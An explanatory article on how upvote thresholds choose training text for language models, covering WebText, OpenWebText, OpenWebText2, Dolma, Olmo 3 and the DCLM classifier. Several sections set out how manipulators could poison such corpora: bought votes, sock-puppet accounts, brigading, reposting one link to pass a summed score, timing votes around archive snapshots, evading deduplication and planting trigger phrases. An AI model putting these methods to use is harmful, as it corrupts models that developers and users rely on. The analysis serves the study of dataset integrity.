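# Upvote thresholds as filters for AI training text, and how easily they can be manipulated

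## What does it mean to choose training text by upvotes?

An upvote threshold is a rule for choosing a language model's training text. Users of a social site vote on posts and comments, and the model's developers keep a piece of text only if its score, or the score of a post that links to it, reaches a fixed number. The best-known example is WebText, which OpenAI built for its 2019 model GPT-2. OpenAI kept web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three points. The rule treats strangers' votes as a sign that a page is worth reading, but people can fake votes, and a fake vote counts as much as an honest one unless the site catches it.

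### Pretraining and the need for a filter

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the words so far, it estimates how likely each possible next word is. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, write the probability of a whole text x, made up of symbols s₁ to sₙ, as a product of such estimates:

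p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". During training, developers run a lot of existing text through the model and adjust its internal numbers to make that text more probable. Pretraining is the first and largest round. Later rounds use smaller sets of examples, for instance to make the model follow instructions. The text used for pretraining is called the pretraining corpus, and training makes whatever it contains more probable, including nonsense.

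Radford and colleagues hoped that a model would learn skills this way as well as vocabulary. Their corpus contained sentences that quote a French phrase and then translate it into English, and they speculated that a large enough model would learn to translate from such passages simply because translating helps to predict them. They therefore wanted a corpus as large and varied as possible.

The open web is the obvious source of training text. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007, copies billions of web pages about once a month and gives the copies away. By its own count, 64 per cent of large language models have trained on its data. It reports that its June 2026 copy held 2.10 billion pages, or about 355 tebibytes uncompressed.

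Much scraped web text is poor training material. Radford and colleagues, who built GPT-2, cite Trinh and Le's finding that a large number of Common Crawl documents were "mostly unintelligible", and they ran into similar trouble in their own first experiments. Trinh and Le got their best results by keeping only the documents most similar to their target test, a set of commonsense puzzles. This didn't suit the GPT-2 team, who did not want to decide in advance what their model would be for. Paying people to sort the whole web was far too expensive, but Reddit's users had already sorted part of it for free. The documentation of OpenWebText2, a public reconstruction of WebText from 2020, calls this "decentralized curation by design".

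The GPT-2 team described a vote score of at least three as a rough indicator that other users had found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". They did not say it indicated accuracy.

### How Reddit keeps score

Reddit consists of many thousands of communities, called subreddits, each with its own subject or purpose. A user starts a discussion in a subreddit by posting a submission, which can be the user's own text, a link to an outside page, or both, according to the glossary in Pew Research Center's *Seven-in-Ten Reddit Users Get News on the Site*. Other users reply with comments. Anyone with an account can vote once on each submission or comment, up or down.

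A submission's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Reddit automatically gives each new submission one upvote, so its score starts at 1. A submission with a score of 3 has received a net two upvotes from other people.

Many Reddit submissions never clear a threshold of two votes. Richard Mills of Lancaster University obtained a complete record of the voting in March 2009 from Reddit's administrators. Of that month's 352,902 submissions, 47.5 per cent received no vote beyond the automatic one, while 7.8 per cent received 80 per cent of all votes. Later data look similar. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) followed 93,019 submissions from the months between September 2013 and January 2014. Most had a final score of 2 or lower, after subtracting the votes the researchers had cast as part of an experiment.

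A page may have a low score because few people saw it, not because readers disliked it. In the busiest subreddit of March 2009, about 70 per cent of submissions drew no further vote, and Mills thought it likely that no one had seen many of them. Whether people see a submission depends heavily on its position on the page, which depends on votes. The ranking formula Mills describes combined a submission's age with the logarithm of its score, so going from 1 point to 10 raised it as much as going from 10 to 100. A few early votes therefore put a submission in front of more people, some of whom then vote.

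Reddit also deliberately displays slightly unreliable scores. To hinder vote bots (programs that imitate voting users), the site used to "fuzz" the separate totals of upvotes and downvotes, making them inexact so that a bot's owner could not tell whether Reddit had cancelled its votes. The difference between the totals remained exact. Glenski and Weninger note that Reddit replaced the totals with a single points figure in July 2014, and its administrators have since vouched for the rankings but not for the exact numbers on display. Anyone who collects Reddit data therefore records a score snapshot, which is the approximate score at one moment, and the score may change afterwards.

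Karma belongs to an account rather than a post. *Towards Understanding the Information Ecosystem Through the Lens of Multiple Web Communities* (2019) describes it as "basically the sum" of the scores of everything the user has posted, though Android Authority cautions that the sum is only approximate. Some subreddits refuse posts from accounts with too little karma or too short a history, which makes old, high-karma accounts useful to own. The GPT-2 paper uses the term loosely, since its "3 karma" means the score of one submission, not the poster's karma.

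Moderators are volunteers who run a single subreddit, set its rules, and can delete posts or ban users there. Administrators, or admins, are Reddit employees who enforce the rules that apply to the whole site. Reddit (2024) states, in a report filed under a Californian law, that moderators do most of the moderation in communities without the company's involvement. Whether a dubious link stays up therefore depends largely on a few volunteers in one subreddit, which the person posting the link chooses.

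### One link's path into a corpus

Suppose a beekeeper publishes a page about treating hives for mites and posts the link in a beekeeping subreddit under a short title. The post starts with a score of 1. Two readers like the look of it and upvote it, nobody downvotes it, and its final score is 3. The two readers may not have opened the page. PPC Land (2026) retells an old Reddit joke about users who comment at length on articles they have not read.

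Months or years later, someone building a corpus obtains a bulk record of Reddit submissions, which lists the address and score snapshot of each. The builder discards every entry below the threshold and merges entries that point to the same address. A program then downloads the remaining pages and removes menus and advertisements, leaving only the running text. Other programs delete near-copies and pages too short to be useful. The mite page passes these filters and becomes one of millions of documents in the corpus.

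A linked page can change between the vote and the download. The program fetches whatever is at the address when it runs, so if the owner has rewritten the page, or sold the site to someone who has, the new text enters the corpus because of votes for the old text.

### What a vote can select

In the beekeeper's case, votes on a Reddit submission were used to select a page on another website, and the text of that page went into the corpus. The website's owner decides what the page says and how long it is. Reddit's moderators can remove the submission, but they have no control over the page.

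Developers can also use votes to select text written on Reddit itself, for instance by keeping only comments that reach a certain score. Under the site's user agreement, everyone who posts grants Reddit a licence that expressly includes training AI models and allows the company to pass the content on to partners. With this method, the text in the corpus is normally the same text that voters read, and a moderator who deletes a comment early enough may keep it out of the data.

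Votes have a less direct influence when developers use them to train a quality classifier, a small model that rates web pages by how closely they resemble a chosen set of good examples. Developers might take pages from well-scored Reddit links as the good examples and random web pages as the contrast, train the classifier to tell the two apart, then run it over all of Common Crawl and keep the pages it rates highly. Most of those pages will never have appeared on Reddit. A single planted page should have little effect on such a system, since it is one example among a great many and still needs a high rating itself to enter the final corpus. A preference that runs through the examples as a whole can have a much larger effect, because the classifier will apply it to billions of pages.

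### Ways of faking the signal

Vote manipulation is the use of fake, bought or coordinated accounts to change a score. Reddit's sitewide rules forbid it, and the company has interpreted the ban broadly. In guidance to news organisations reproduced by Poynter (2014), Reddit told journalists not to share their own submissions around the office for upvotes, because it considered that "vote cheating".

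A bought account is one that its creator has sold to someone else. Buyers value its age and karma, which can meet a subreddit's entry requirements and make the new owner look like a regular. Reddit's user agreement forbids selling or transferring accounts without the company's written approval.

Sybil accounts are many accounts that one party controls and presents as separate people. Security researchers use the term for attacks on computer networks, and a commentator in Bitcoin Magazine argued that social media votes had probably been attacked in the same way as the Bitcoin network. Making such accounts takes more patience than skill. Vice reported on a research team that created some through web proxies, solved the site's CAPTCHAs by hand, and then used the accounts to move posts both up and down.

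Brigading means that members of one group vote together on content in another community. Participants in Reddit's gun debate, interviewed for *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (2024), described it as an attack in which outsiders downvote posts that fit a community's norms in order to discourage discussion. Groups can also upvote together, so under a threshold rule a dozen people can get a page into a corpus or keep one out. Brigading is hard to police because each account may belong to a different real person.

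A poisoned document is a text that someone plants in training data to change a model's behavior. Fake votes are one way to get it there, but a well-written poisoned document may also get real votes. Text with fake votes isn't always poisoned, since a shopkeeper may buy votes for a truthful page.

### Who would want text in a corpus

People were rigging Reddit votes to attract visitors long before the votes had anything to do with language models. Quartz's *How to get to the top of Reddit*, an article about accusations against the picture site Quickmeme, called gaming the system "something of a cottage industry". MarTech's *Caught Redd-Handed* reported that the main news subreddit had banned links to the Russian site RT.com over alleged spamming and vote manipulation. Glenski and Weninger explain the appeal with a rule of thumb that about 90 per cent of social media users only look while the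 other 10 per cent vote or write, so whoever can sway that 10 per cent decides what the rest see.

The same people can also benefit from getting their text into a training corpus. A marketer may want a chatbot to describe a product favourably, and a propagandist may want a model's answers to draw partly on a preferred account of a war. Others want to shape how future models reason or behave, whether by argument or by planting a phrase that triggers a hidden response. The text could affect people who have never used Reddit, long after Reddit users have stopped reading the original post.

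A low threshold suits all of them because it is easy to meet. Getting traffic requires reaching a front page, against competitors with thousands of votes, but getting a page into a WebText-style corpus takes only two votes from other accounts and no audience. A quiet subreddit is ideal, since few people are around to downvote or report the link. If a page with a score of 3 enters the corpus on the same terms as one with 30,000, there is no reason to seek a higher score.

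Publishing the rule also helps manipulators, who learn which site to use and how many votes a link needs. Reddit displays the score, so anyone can check roughly whether a link has reached the threshold. Manipulators cannot easily check whether the link entered the dataset, because OpenAI released neither WebText nor the code that produced it. Someone who plants a link today also has to guess whether and when any developer will collect it, and whether that developer will look at votes at all.

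## How did WebText and its copies apply the three-point rule?

Two paragraphs of the GPT-2 paper describe how OpenAI made WebText. Everyone who has since tried to rebuild the corpus has worked from those paragraphs and guessed the rest, so the copies differ from the original and from one another. One copy includes pages that received no votes except the poster's own.

### WebText, step by step

Radford and colleagues took every outbound link on Reddit (one that leads off the site) and kept those with at least 3 karma, 45 million in all. They extracted the text with two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, then removed duplicates, applied some "heuristic based cleaning" that they did not describe, and took out every Wikipedia article. This left slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 GB of text. The team called this version preliminary, and it includes links only up to December 2017.

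Fewer than one in five of the 45 million links became a document in WebText. The dataset keeps only text, and Reddit users link to many pictures and videos, so much of the loss was probably unrelated to quality. WebText also excludes Wikipedia, because so many other datasets draw on it that including it would have made it harder to tell whether GPT-2 had already seen the material in its tests.

Radford and colleagues filtered by votes because checking a full web scrape by hand would have cost too much, but they did not explain why they chose a threshold of three rather than two or ten. A submission starts with a score of 1, so three is the lowest threshold that requires upvotes from at least two other users.

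Reddit users often post the same page several times, in different subreddits. OpenAI's two paragraphs on WebText also do not specify whether one of those submissions must reach 3 or whether their scores count together. EleutherAI, a research group that later built its own version of the corpus, takes the rule to mean a single submission. The first step in its *WebText Background* is to collect addresses from all submissions "with 3 or higher score". This is the natural reading.

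Outsiders can check a little of this against a sample. OpenAI released 250,000 documents from the part of WebText it had set aside for testing, according to a copy of its notes on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. *OpenGPT-2*, in which Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe their attempt to reproduce GPT-2, reports that these documents ranged from 40 to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-2 could take in at most 1,024 tokens at once, so OpenAI may have cut longer pages off at that length. The minimum is more informative about the filter, because it means that a page with only two or three sentences could get into WebText.

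### WebText2 and its weight in GPT-3

OpenAI researchers enlarged WebText for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), adding Reddit links from January to October 2018 and calling the result WebText2. They kept the minimum of 3 karma for nearly the same reason as before, as a rough guide to whether people found a link "interesting or useful". WebText2 has 20.3 million documents, 96 GB of text and 22.9 billion tokens, of which they reserved 660 million for testing.

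The years up to the end of 2017 yielded about 8 million documents, and the next ten months seem to have added another 12 million. Reddit was growing, but hardly fast enough to explain that. OpenAI most likely also changed how it extracted or cleaned the pages, which would fit its description of the first version as preliminary, but Kaplan and colleagues do not comment on the jump. The corpus more than doubled under the same vote rule, so the number of pages that get in also depends heavily on the other steps.

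OpenAI then used WebText2 to train GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists the training data as 410 billion tokens of filtered Common Crawl, 19 billion of WebText2, 67 billion from two collections of books and 3 billion from Wikipedia. WebText2 was under 4 per cent of the available text, but OpenAI drew 22 per cent of the training examples from it. The team deliberately sampled the datasets it considered better more often, and accepted "a small amount of overfitting" (learning particular passages too closely) as a result.

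As a result, GPT-3 went through WebText2 about 2.9 times during training, but was trained on less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text. (At 19 billion tokens, the number of passes should be nearer 3.5. The figure of 2.9 fits the 22.9 billion tokens that Kaplan and colleagues counted, so the GPT-3 team may have calculated it before a further round of deduplication.) A page in WebText2 had over six times the exposure of an equally long page in the Common Crawl portion, so someone who wanted GPT-3 to train on a particular page would have gained much more from two Reddit upvotes than from its inclusion in the crawl.

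### Did OpenWebText use a threshold?

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released OpenWebText in 2019 so that other researchers could work with something like WebText. According to their announcement page, *OpenWebText Corpus* (2019), they first extracted "all Reddit post urls" from a dataset of submissions. They merged repeated links and dropped any that did not lead to an ordinary web page. They then downloaded the pages, extracted the text with Newspaper, and used a language-detection program to discard pages that were not in English. Removing near-copies and documents with fewer than 128 tokens left 8,013,769 documents, or 40 GB.

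The test for near-copies works on runs of five consecutive words. Take the set of all such runs in document A and the set in document B. The similarity of the two documents is the number of runs they share, divided by the number of different runs in the two together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two documents had a similarity above 0.5, Gokaslan and Cohen deleted one as a copy. Comparing every pair among millions of documents would take far too long, so they used locality-sensitive hashing to reduce each document to a short numerical signature and compared only documents whose signatures partly matched. Deleting copies stops anyone from filling the corpus with one text posted at many addresses, but it is easy to evade by changing every fifth word, which leaves no five-word run intact.

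Gokaslan and Cohen do not mention votes on the announcement page. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Open Web Text Corpus* (2019) and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "openwebtext"*, the catalogue entries where many researchers find the corpus, repeat the announcement almost word for word. Someone who read only these pages would conclude that OpenWebText contains every usable English page that Reddit users linked to, regardless of score.

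OpenWebText very probably did filter links by score, although its announcement doesn't mention a threshold. In their longer account, Gokaslan and colleagues write that they followed WebText in taking links "with more than 3 up-votes". They also say there that they removed Wikipedia, another step missing from the announcement, which suggests that the announcement is just an abbreviated version. The size of the corpus also suggests a threshold. EleutherAI later collected text from Reddit links up to April 2020 without any threshold, and had 69.5 million documents before it removed near-copies. Restricting those to English and to an earlier period would shrink them a good deal, but OpenWebText's 8 million documents are much easier to explain if low-scoring links were missing from the start.

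The threshold is less clear. "More than 3" literally means at least 4. *RoBERTa* (2019), the paper on a language model that used OpenWebText as one of its five training corpora, gives "at least three upvotes," but its description may follow OpenAI's. Upvotes and score also differ, but the difference probably didn't matter here because Reddit no longer published separate upvote and downvote totals by then.

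Other people's code can't settle the question either. A separate public re-creation of WebText had a default threshold of 3, which users could change, according to SourcePulse's summary of the project, *openwebtext by jcpeterson*. But Gokaslan and Cohen adapted a different program. They promised to release more of their own code, but EleutherAI reported in 2020 that the original code was unavailable. The safest conclusion is that OpenWebText had a threshold of three or four points, apparently applied to individual submissions.

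Whatever the exact rule, the copy produced a similar model. Gokaslan and colleagues trained a model of GPT-2's largest size on it, and that model predicted the text in most standard test sets about as well as OpenAI's did. They estimated the cloud computing cost at about $50,000. They had tried several times to ask the GPT-2 team about details but received no useful answer.

### OpenWebText2 adds the scores together

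EleutherAI wanted a corpus that was larger and easier to check. OpenWebText stopped at December 2017 and included only English, so the group started again from Reddit's complete record of submissions between 2005 and April 2020, kept all languages, and published its code and a description of each stage. The result, OpenWebText2, became one of 22 parts of the Pile, an 825 GiB collection of training text described in *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021). Like OpenAI, EleutherAI used net upvotes "as a proxy for outgoing link quality", but it counted them differently.

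EleutherAI's *Dataset Replication* gives instructions for rebuilding the corpus. One program goes through the monthly files of Reddit submissions and lists each linked address with the score, subreddit, title and posting time of every submission that linked to it. Another program downloads the pages. A third adds up the scores of all the submissions for each address and keeps the page if the total is at least 3. The last stage removes near-copies, using signatures made with only ten hash functions. The probability that a function gives two documents the same value equals their similarity, so ten functions estimate a true similarity of 0.5 with a typical error of about 0.16.

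According to the appendix to *The Pile*, Gao and colleagues applied the same rule, removing addresses with an aggregate score below 3. The appendix places this step before the download, while the instructions place a score check after it, but the order doesn't change which pages end up in the filtered corpus.

To see what the change does, suppose Reddit users have posted a page n times. On submission number i, other people have cast uᵢ upvotes and dᵢ downvotes. With the author's automatic vote, the score of that submission is

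sᵢ = 1 + uᵢ − dᵢ

Under the per-post rule, at least one sᵢ has to reach 3, so at least one submission needs a net two upvotes from other people. Under the summed rule, the condition is

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = n + (u₁ − d₁) + … + (uₙ − dₙ) ≥ 3

Each submission now contributes one point. If a page is submitted three times and nobody votes on any of the submissions, the total is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and the page passes.

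| Scores of the page's submissions | Highest score | Total | Per-post rule | Summed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | keeps the page | keeps the page |
| 2 and 1 | 2 | 3 | drops it | keeps it |
| 1, 1 and 1 | 1 | 3 | drops it | keeps it |
| 4 and −2 | 4 | 2 | keeps it | drops it |

EleutherAI acknowledges the difference, writing that "the bar is slightly lower in some cases" and that a negative score on one submission can offset a positive score on another. This is a reasonable defence for an ordinary page. If three strangers each post the same page, that may be better evidence of interest than two upvotes on a single post, since posting a link takes more effort than upvoting.

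The three submissions may all come from one person. The procedure does not compare the accounts behind them, and the information that EleutherAI saved with each page does not include the poster's name. One account can therefore meet the summed rule by posting the same link in three quiet subreddits, whereas the per-post rule requires two more accounts or two willing readers. This makes the bar for planting a page a good deal lower than "slightly" implies. Submissions without outside votes are very common, as Mills's figures showed.

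The summed rule adds scores only for the same address, so votes for an article that appears on two websites are counted separately.

OpenWebText2's files list the individual submission scores for each page, so anyone with a copy could count the pages that got in this way, without any single submission reaching 3.

The filtered version of OpenWebText2 has 17,103,059 documents and 65.86 GB of text. The raw version, for which EleutherAI only merged repeated addresses, has 69,547,149 documents and 193.89 GB. Together, the threshold and the removal of near-copies cut the number of documents by about three quarters, though the published totals don't show how much each step removed. The filtered corpus is smaller than OpenAI's WebText2, even though it covers eighteen more months, includes languages other than English, and generally used a looser vote rule.

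Developers gave OpenWebText2 extra weight as well. It makes up 10 per cent of the Pile, which includes each OpenWebText2 document twice. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model with 530 billion parameters was trained with OpenWebText2 weighted at 19.3 per cent, which meant 3.6 passes over its 14.8 billion tokens. Gao and colleagues also used OpenWebText2 as the example of good writing when they trained a classifier to filter Common Crawl, so its vote rule had some influence on the selection of pages that had never appeared on Reddit.

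### When was the score recorded?

Applying the three-point rule requires a snapshot of Reddit scores. OpenAI did not disclose where it got its scores. The people who built the public copies took theirs from Pushshift, an archive that began collecting Reddit data in 2015 and published it in large monthly files. Moderators of a subreddit for sharing datasets built Pushshift, and its search service came to cover more than four billion comments and submissions.

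The age of a snapshot matters because most submissions are ignored at first. A program that copied each submission seconds after it appeared would record a score of 1 for almost all of them, so hardly any page would pass a per-post threshold. If the program waited a month, it would record something close to the final score.

Pushshift's scores for submissions from before 2015 should be nearly final, apart from the small inaccuracies that Reddit adds. The archive goes back to Reddit's first year, 2005, and it must have collected the early posts long after voting on them had ended.

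For later submissions, it is uncertain when Pushshift recorded the scores. Pushshift followed Reddit in real time, but EleutherAI notes that Pushshift's monthly files normally appeared a few months late. A file released in June could still contain a score recorded within a minute of a post appearing in March. OpenWebText2 does not resolve this, because EleutherAI saved the time each submission appeared but not the time its score was recorded. A researcher working from the corpus alone therefore cannot tell whether a score of 3 was recorded an hour or a year after the submission appeared.

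The timing of Pushshift's snapshot can let a manipulated page pass or make an honest one fail. Suppose someone posts a link on Monday and buys two upvotes that evening. Pushshift records a score of 3 on Tuesday, and on Friday Reddit detects the bought votes and cancels them. The public score falls back to 1, but Pushshift's record still shows 3, so the page passes. It would have failed if Pushshift had recorded the score before the votes were bought or after Reddit cancelled them. An honest page that gathers votes slowly can fail if the snapshot comes too soon. Since manipulators do not know when the snapshot will happen, it is safest for them to get the votes early and make sure that Reddit does not cancel them afterwards.

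None of the stages EleutherAI describes checks whether a submission was removed, and EleutherAI saved no marker that would show this. A submission that a moderator deleted as spam therefore counts as much as one that stayed up, if the monthly file contains its link and a high enough score. Pushshift's operators could detect at least some removals, because its search service marked comments that a user or a moderator had removed.

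According to Archive Team, a volunteer group that preserves websites, Reddit announced restrictions and a paid tier for bulk access to its data in April 2023, and Pushshift, the source of these scores, stopped collecting on 1 May. Another project, Arctic Shift, now distributes the old monthly files along with newer data that it collects itself, so people can still build a corpus in the same way. The finished OpenWebText2 is harder to get, and Hugging Face's *OpenWebText2* entry describes it as defunct because the source files are no longer available.

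### What a score leaves out

Reddit combines upvotes and downvotes into a single score. A post starts at 1, so it can reach 3 with two upvotes or with 102 upvotes and 100 downvotes. A score threshold can't distinguish a page that two people liked from one that split a large audience almost evenly.

The score also does not show who voted. Two votes from ten-year-old accounts count as much as two from accounts that one person opened that morning. Reddit does not publish who voted for what, so anyone rebuilding a corpus from monthly files cannot tell these cases apart and has to rely on Reddit having cancelled fake votes before the snapshot.

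Information about the subreddit was available, but the corpus builders chose not to use it. Some subreddits have strict moderators who delete weak links within minutes. Others have no active moderators, and anyone can open a new subreddit, become its moderator and post links there without interference. Each published threshold applies equally to every subreddit. EleutherAI did save the subreddit name for every submission, so a user of OpenWebText2 could apply a stricter rule, such as dropping pages submitted only to subreddits with a handful of members, but would need to find the membership figures elsewhere.

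Pushshift's documentation recommends searching by score to find better comments, but cautions that a high-scoring comment "isn't necessarily always a quality comment".

### The corpora side by side

| Corpus | What must reach the threshold | Threshold | Links posted | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebText | One submission, on the usual reading | At least 3 | Up to December 2017 | Slightly over 8 million documents, 40 GB |
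| WebText2 | One submission, on the usual reading | At least 3 | Up to October 2018 | 20.3 million documents, 96 GB |
| OpenWebText | Probably one submission | "More than 3 up-votes" in the longer account; none in the announcement | Up to December 2017 | 8,013,769 documents, 40 GB |
| OpenWebText2, filtered | All submissions of an address, added together | At least 3 | 2005 to April 2020 | 17,103,059 documents, 65.86 GB |
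| OpenWebText2, raw | Nothing | None | 2005 to April 2020 | 69,547,149 documents, 193.89 GB |

OpenWebText is the easiest corpus in the table for researchers to use today. The 13.5 GB download from Hugging Face unpacks to about 42 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop, and the text resembles GPT-2's training data. *OpenWebText*, an entry in the Awesome Papers index, reports 72,481 downloads from Hugging Face, lists three papers that use the corpus, and gives 2025 as the year it first appeared in the index. The index covers only part of the literature, so the true number of papers is almost certainly higher, but the entry shows that recent research still used a corpus based on votes from 2017 and earlier.

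Votes bought today cannot affect that research, because Gokaslan and Cohen downloaded the pages in 2019. Manipulation would matter only for a new corpus built from recent Reddit data, or for one of the newer ways of using votes.

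## How are votes used to select training text today?

OpenAI chose pages for WebText by the votes on Reddit links to them, but developers of recent public corpora rarely do this. Some developers apply a minimum score to text posted on the voting site itself. Others use votes to pick the good examples for training a quality classifier, which then selects pages from the whole web. The classifier matters more than the minimum score, because votes on about 100,000 Reddit threads can influence the selection of billions of pages, most of which no Reddit user ever voted on.

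### Minimum scores for comments and answers

Dolma is a three-trillion-token corpus that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, built for its open OLMo models. Reddit supplies 89 billion of those tokens, just under 3 per cent. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) took the posts from Pushshift and treated each submission and comment as a separate document, because small test models did better with that format than with whole threads joined together. They dropped every comment with a score below 3, so a comment, like a WebText link, needs a net two upvotes from other people to be kept.

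The team cites WebText as a precedent for the rule. It adds that low-scoring comments are more likely to be deep in a thread or to lead to "emotionally-charged discourse". Neither reason concerns accuracy, and a comment's depth is partly luck. Few people read the tenth reply in a chain, so a careful correction posted there will usually score too low to be included.

Dolma's other rules are stricter than WebText's. Soldaini and colleagues removed comments shorter than 500 characters, about a paragraph, and submissions shorter than 400. They also discarded anything that its author had deleted or labelled as adult content, or that a moderator had removed. OpenAI's short account of WebText mentions no such step.

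Soldaini and colleagues also excluded everything from 26,123 banned or adult subreddits. To make the list, they merged several existing records of banned subreddits and added any subreddit where more than 10 per cent of posts carried an adult tag. The list removes a lot of unpleasant text, but it does not block posts in a new, unwatched subreddit unless Reddit has already banned it.

The Dolma paper states a minimum vote count for comments only. If submissions had no minimum, a 400-character text post could enter Dolma with only its author's automatic vote. Anyone trying to plant text would then do better to write a new post than to reply to someone else's.

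Gao and colleagues set a similar threshold for the part of the Pile that comes from Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. They kept at most three answers to each question, and only answers with at least three upvotes. This is slightly stricter than a threshold of three on Reddit, because a new Stack Exchange answer starts at 0 and a new Reddit post starts at 1. The method also suits Stack Exchange answers better than Reddit links, because people vote on the answer itself and many voters have tried the advice.

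### Reddit text in Olmo 3

Ai2 has since moved away from Dolma's approach. *Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on its next generation of models, lists no Reddit source in the main pretraining mix, which is 76.1 per cent Common Crawl pages and 13.6 per cent academic PDFs. The rest is code, mathematical web pages, scientific papers and a little Wikipedia.

Ai2 also used Reddit text in midtraining, a shorter stage after pretraining for which it selected 100 billion tokens of better or more specialised text. A dataset called Reddit-to-Flashcards supplies 5.9 per cent of those tokens. To make it, Ai2 chose subreddits on academic subjects and had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, rewrite pairs of submissions and comments as multiple-choice questions.

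*FlexOlmo* (2025), a paper on a related model, describes what appears to be the same procedure in more detail. The researchers joined each submission only to its highest-scoring direct reply. They list no minimum score, so votes only decide which reply is kept within a thread. If a submission has a single reply, that reply is kept even with a score of 1. They reused Dolma's list of 26,123 subreddits and also dropped posts by accounts that were probably bots.

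To find academic subreddits, the researchers searched the remaining threads with questions adapted from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and kept the 151 subreddits whose threads came up most often. Rewriting the text as quiz questions then raised a model's MMLU accuracy from 0.62 to 0.66. This gain is less impressive because they had used MMLU both to choose the subreddits and to design the question formats. Ai2 saw a similar pattern in its tests for Olmo 3. In a short training run, replacing half of the web text with Reddit-to-Flashcards raised the MMLU score from 55.6 to 58.8 but lowered the score on school maths problems from 22.4 to 21.2.

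When another model rewrites a thread as a quiz, a secret trigger phrase planted in a comment is unlikely to survive, because the exact wording disappears. A planted false claim could survive, and it would look more authoritative as the marked answer to an exam question than it did in the original comment. No one can manipulate this dataset now, because the researchers' copy of Reddit ends in March 2023.

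### How a classifier learns from good examples

A minimum score can only select text that voters had a chance to see. To get around this, developers train a quality classifier on good examples and random web pages, then keep the pages it scores highest in a large crawl.

Most of the projects described below use fastText, an open-source program that Facebook researchers released in 2016. It is crude but fast enough to score billions of pages cheaply. During training, fastText learns a short list of numbers, called a vector, for every word. To score a document of m words it averages their vectors, e₁ to eₘ, and compares the average with a set of learned weights w:

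s = σ( (w · e₁ + w · e₂ + … + w · eₘ) / m )

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Each word pushes the average up or down by its own fixed amount, w · eᵢ, wherever it appears in the document. Developers can also have the program count pairs of neighbouring words, which captures a little word order. The program does not check whether a sentence is true or even makes sense.

The score s estimates the probability that the document came from the good set. Let P(x) be how common a text x is among the good examples and Q(x) how common it is on the web at large. If the two training sets are the same size, a perfect classifier would give

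s(x) = P(x) / (P(x) + Q(x))

This increases with the ratio P(x)/Q(x). "Quality" here means being more typical of the chosen examples than of the web, so it depends on who chose the examples and how.

Votes on Reddit links had an early influence on training text through WebText, which OpenAI also used to choose Common Crawl pages, the largest part of GPT-3's training data. It trained a simple classifier with WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books as good examples and raw Common Crawl pages as the contrast. The probability of keeping a page works out at (2 − s)⁻⁹, where s is the classifier's score. Pages scoring 1 were always kept, while those scoring 0.5 had about a 2.6 per cent chance and those scoring 0 about 0.2 per cent. Gao and colleagues' classifier for the Pile worked in much the same way.

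### The DCLM recipe

The most influential classifier of this kind came out of a project to compare datasets fairly. In *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) gathered 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text and fixed a standard way of training models on it, so that differences in performance between models were likely due to the choice of data.

The main measure of performance was CORE, an average over 22 tests on which 0 means random guessing and 100 means a perfect score. In a trial with models of 1.4 billion parameters, filtering with a fastText classifier raised CORE from 27.5 to 30.2. Asking a larger language model to judge each page raised it to only 28.6. Keeping the pages on the most linked-to sites, as measured by PageRank, lowered it to 26.1.

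Li and colleagues built their best classifier as follows:

1. They took 100,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers, most of them written by AI models.
2. They added threads from r/explainlikeimfive (ELI5), a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations. They joined each question to its highest-scoring answer, choosing the longest answer if there was a tie.
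3. They kept a thread only if the question had a score of at least 0, the best answer had a score of at least 5, and there were at least three comments.
4. They used 200,000 good examples in all, which implies about 100,000 ELI5 threads, and 200,000 random web pages as the contrast.
5. They trained fastText on single words and pairs of words, scored every page in the crawl, and kept the top 10 per cent.

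The minimum score for the question excludes very little, because a question starts at 1 and fails only if at least two more people vote it down than up. The answer needs a net four upvotes from other people. That is twice what WebText required, although here the votes only make a thread eligible as an example.

The resulting corpus, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens in about 3.2 billion documents, or roughly 32,000 documents for each ELI5 thread among the good examples.

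Li and colleagues also tested other sets of good examples. For each set, they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens from the pages the classifier chose.

| Good examples | Share of pages kept | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books, as for GPT-3 | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |
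| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| No classifier | all | 38.3 | 25.4 |

The last row comes from a separate experiment in the same paper, with the same model size and training settings. It suggests that, for three of the four sets of good examples, using the classifier led to lower CORE scores than using no classifier. The MMLU scores are not very informative, because guessing scores 25 on that test and most of these models scored barely higher.

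### Why the comparison does not isolate votes

The set with ELI5 threads, which were selected by votes, performed best, but the comparison does not show that the votes were the reason. Half of the good examples came from OpenHermes and were chosen without votes. No classifier was trained on ELI5 alone. None was trained on ELI5 threads with average or badly scored answers either, and that test is needed to tell whether the highest-scored answers were more useful to the classifier than ordinary ones.

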